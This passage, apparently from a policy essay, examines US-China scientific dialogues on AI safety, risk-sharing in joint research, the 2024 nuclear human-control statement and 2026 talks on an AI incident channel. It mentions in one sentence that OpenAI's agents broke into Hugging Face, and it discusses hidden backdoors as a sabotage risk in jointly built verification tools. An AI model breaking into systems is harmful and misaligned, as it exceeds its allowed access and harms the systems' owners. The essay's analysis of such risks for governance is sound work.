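Yao, Xue and Zeng each have standing in Beijing that few foreign scientists could match. Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his two decades of work there. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry set up in 2019 and which published national principles that year. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has sat on the same committee and leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He briefed the UN Security Council on AI in 2023.

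None of this proves that these scientists changed Chinese policy. Xi's letter concerned education and research, not catastrophic risks. Two other computer scientists, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership, at its study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025. At the second session, Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. The Venice participants had wanted something similar, but Chinese leaders also use similar language about floods and epidemics.

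China's AI Safety Governance Framework, as revised in September 2025, addresses loss of control, which is probably the clearest sign that the subject has entered official thinking. The revision appeared only two months after the Shanghai dialogue, and a national framework usually takes longer than that to draft, so earlier advice from Chinese scientists is a more likely source than the dialogue.

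Governments can also influence the experts. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing with close ties to the Chinese government. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and several state bodies, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. None came from an American university or frontier lab, and every institution in the writing group was Chinese.

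The framework treats loss of control and other major risks as a common problem. It also calls for a governance system centred on the United Nations, criticises "technological blockades" and adopts Xi's phrase about a community with a shared future for humankind. All of these were already Chinese positions. The list of contributors includes people who only commented, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's colleagues abroad need not agree with all of it. An American official could still learn from the document which safety measures Chinese institutions are willing to discuss, but would struggle to tell the scientists' views from the state's.

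The same difficulty affects the dialogues. Chinese participants are useful to Americans partly because they can reach officials, but people that close to officials have reason not to contradict them. Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union suggests that this closeness can be valuable once a leader is willing to act. But it also makes a joint statement poor evidence of what scientists on both sides independently think.

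### What rivals can safely study together

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research the United States and China could share at acceptable risk. They considered the danger that joint work might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile participant a chance to do damage. The table summarises their discussion of three areas.

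| Danger | Verification methods | Shared protocols | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI in general | Mostly unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, but probably slight |
| Helps the rival catch up | Avoidable if both sides confirm only known facts | Minimal | Possible, but easier to notice |
| Exposes other secrets | A real concern | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Depends on what is shared |
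| Allows sabotage | Hidden backdoors | Little, though states may bend standards | Backdoors and misuse of computing power |

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. An inspector might confirm that a company trained a model on a particular dataset without trying to find out what else the company knows. The Open Skies Treaty worked on the same principle, as its members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

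Joint development also helps with verification, because neither government is likely to trust a measuring device that the other designed alone. The main danger of building it together is that one side could hide a flaw that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They acknowledge that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and that methods for measuring the use of chips are still at an early stage.

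Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because they contain little worth stealing. They cover what everyone already knows, such as how to secure a model or what counts as an AI incident. But they are also easier to turn to national advantage, because a state may try to write its own companies' methods into an international standard.

Sharing infrastructure such as computing power is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may require knowledge that no government wants a rival to have. This is awkward for scientists because testing is one of the few policies AI safety researchers agree on.

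The ranking is plausible, but Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation in each area, not what it would achieve. A protocol may be safe to share because it changes little. Cooperation on verification seems more worthwhile, since the lack of verification is one of the main obstacles to an agreement. The 22 authors include Bengio and two employees of the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding that such cooperation can work. None lists a Chinese affiliation, so the analysis shows what Western researchers think a government could risk, and Chinese officials might rank the areas differently.

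### The security objections

Critics of research ties worry first that capabilities will leak. Even sharing safety research can carry this risk, because safety methods can also make a system more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots better behaved and helped make them a commercial success. Knowledge can also travel with people who leave a laboratory. Kai-Fu Lee, the first director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But researchers around the world also benefited from the laboratory, adopting the "residual networks" that a team there devised in 2015.

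Espionage is another legitimate worry. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while he worked with Chinese companies. But he already had access as an employee, so a ban on joint safety papers would not have stopped him. The worry is strongest where a joint project would give foreign researchers access to systems or data they could not otherwise see.

The earlier illustration suggests how much leakage a government should tolerate. At an accident probability of 0.10, the state loses 20 if it carries on, 40 under an agreement that the rival may well break, and 13 under an agreement with good inspections. Without working inspections the state would do better to carry on, so they are worth 7 to it. If joint research has a 30 percent chance of producing them, and an agreement would follow, the research is worth 2.1. The government should refuse to take part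 if it expects to lose more than that from leaks. A joint study of how to count chips might pass this test, but handing over an unreleased model almost certainly would not.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. A state could respect it and still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. The published wording is therefore narrower than the description by Bucknall and colleagues, who write that the leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

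By then, scientists and other experts had discussed military AI for years, including in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. But officials could draw more directly on a promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. American negotiators could therefore ask China to accept a commitment that their own government had already made.

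People from outside the research networks also led the official dialogue that preceded the statement. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, Tarun Chhabra, one of the security analysts behind the chip controls, helped to lead the American side, and a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Unofficial talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded Xi, who gave up little by making the promise if he had no plan to let a machine launch China's missiles.

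### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chinese reports called this the first such dialogue, although the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September dialogue. Neither is a scientist, and both were there mainly to negotiate trade.

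Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

The clearest link to unofficial talks comes from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster. It consulted central participants in Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator before writing *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, about the next round of US-China AI talks in November. It named three likely subjects: a shared definition of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider exchanges that include other countries. Bessent's list, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation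 and competition* (2026), included the incident channel, methods for testing models before release, and human judgement.

The Venice participants would have hoped for the overlap on incidents, but officials could have got the idea elsewhere. The Cold War hotline was an obvious precedent, and in 2021 NSCAI had proposed talks with China about unsafe military systems. Two months before the summit, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which gave both governments another reason to want a warning. Once the attack and the summit had created an agenda, the scientists' proposal may have helped officials fill it in. The commentary shows that somebody close to the Chinese state thought the scientists' views worth hearing, but not which of the ideas came from them.

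Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump then announced they would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

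The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but it has less official backing. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but not military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, which the American government had not answered.

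United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that it was still planned for that month. It is unclear whether the officials met on that date. Competition between the two countries continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

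Chris McGuire, who helped design the original chip controls, thinks the September agreement may be about as much cooperation as the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. Researchers would then hold the kind of permanent post that Haas considered necessary for lasting influence, but only because leaders had already decided to talk.
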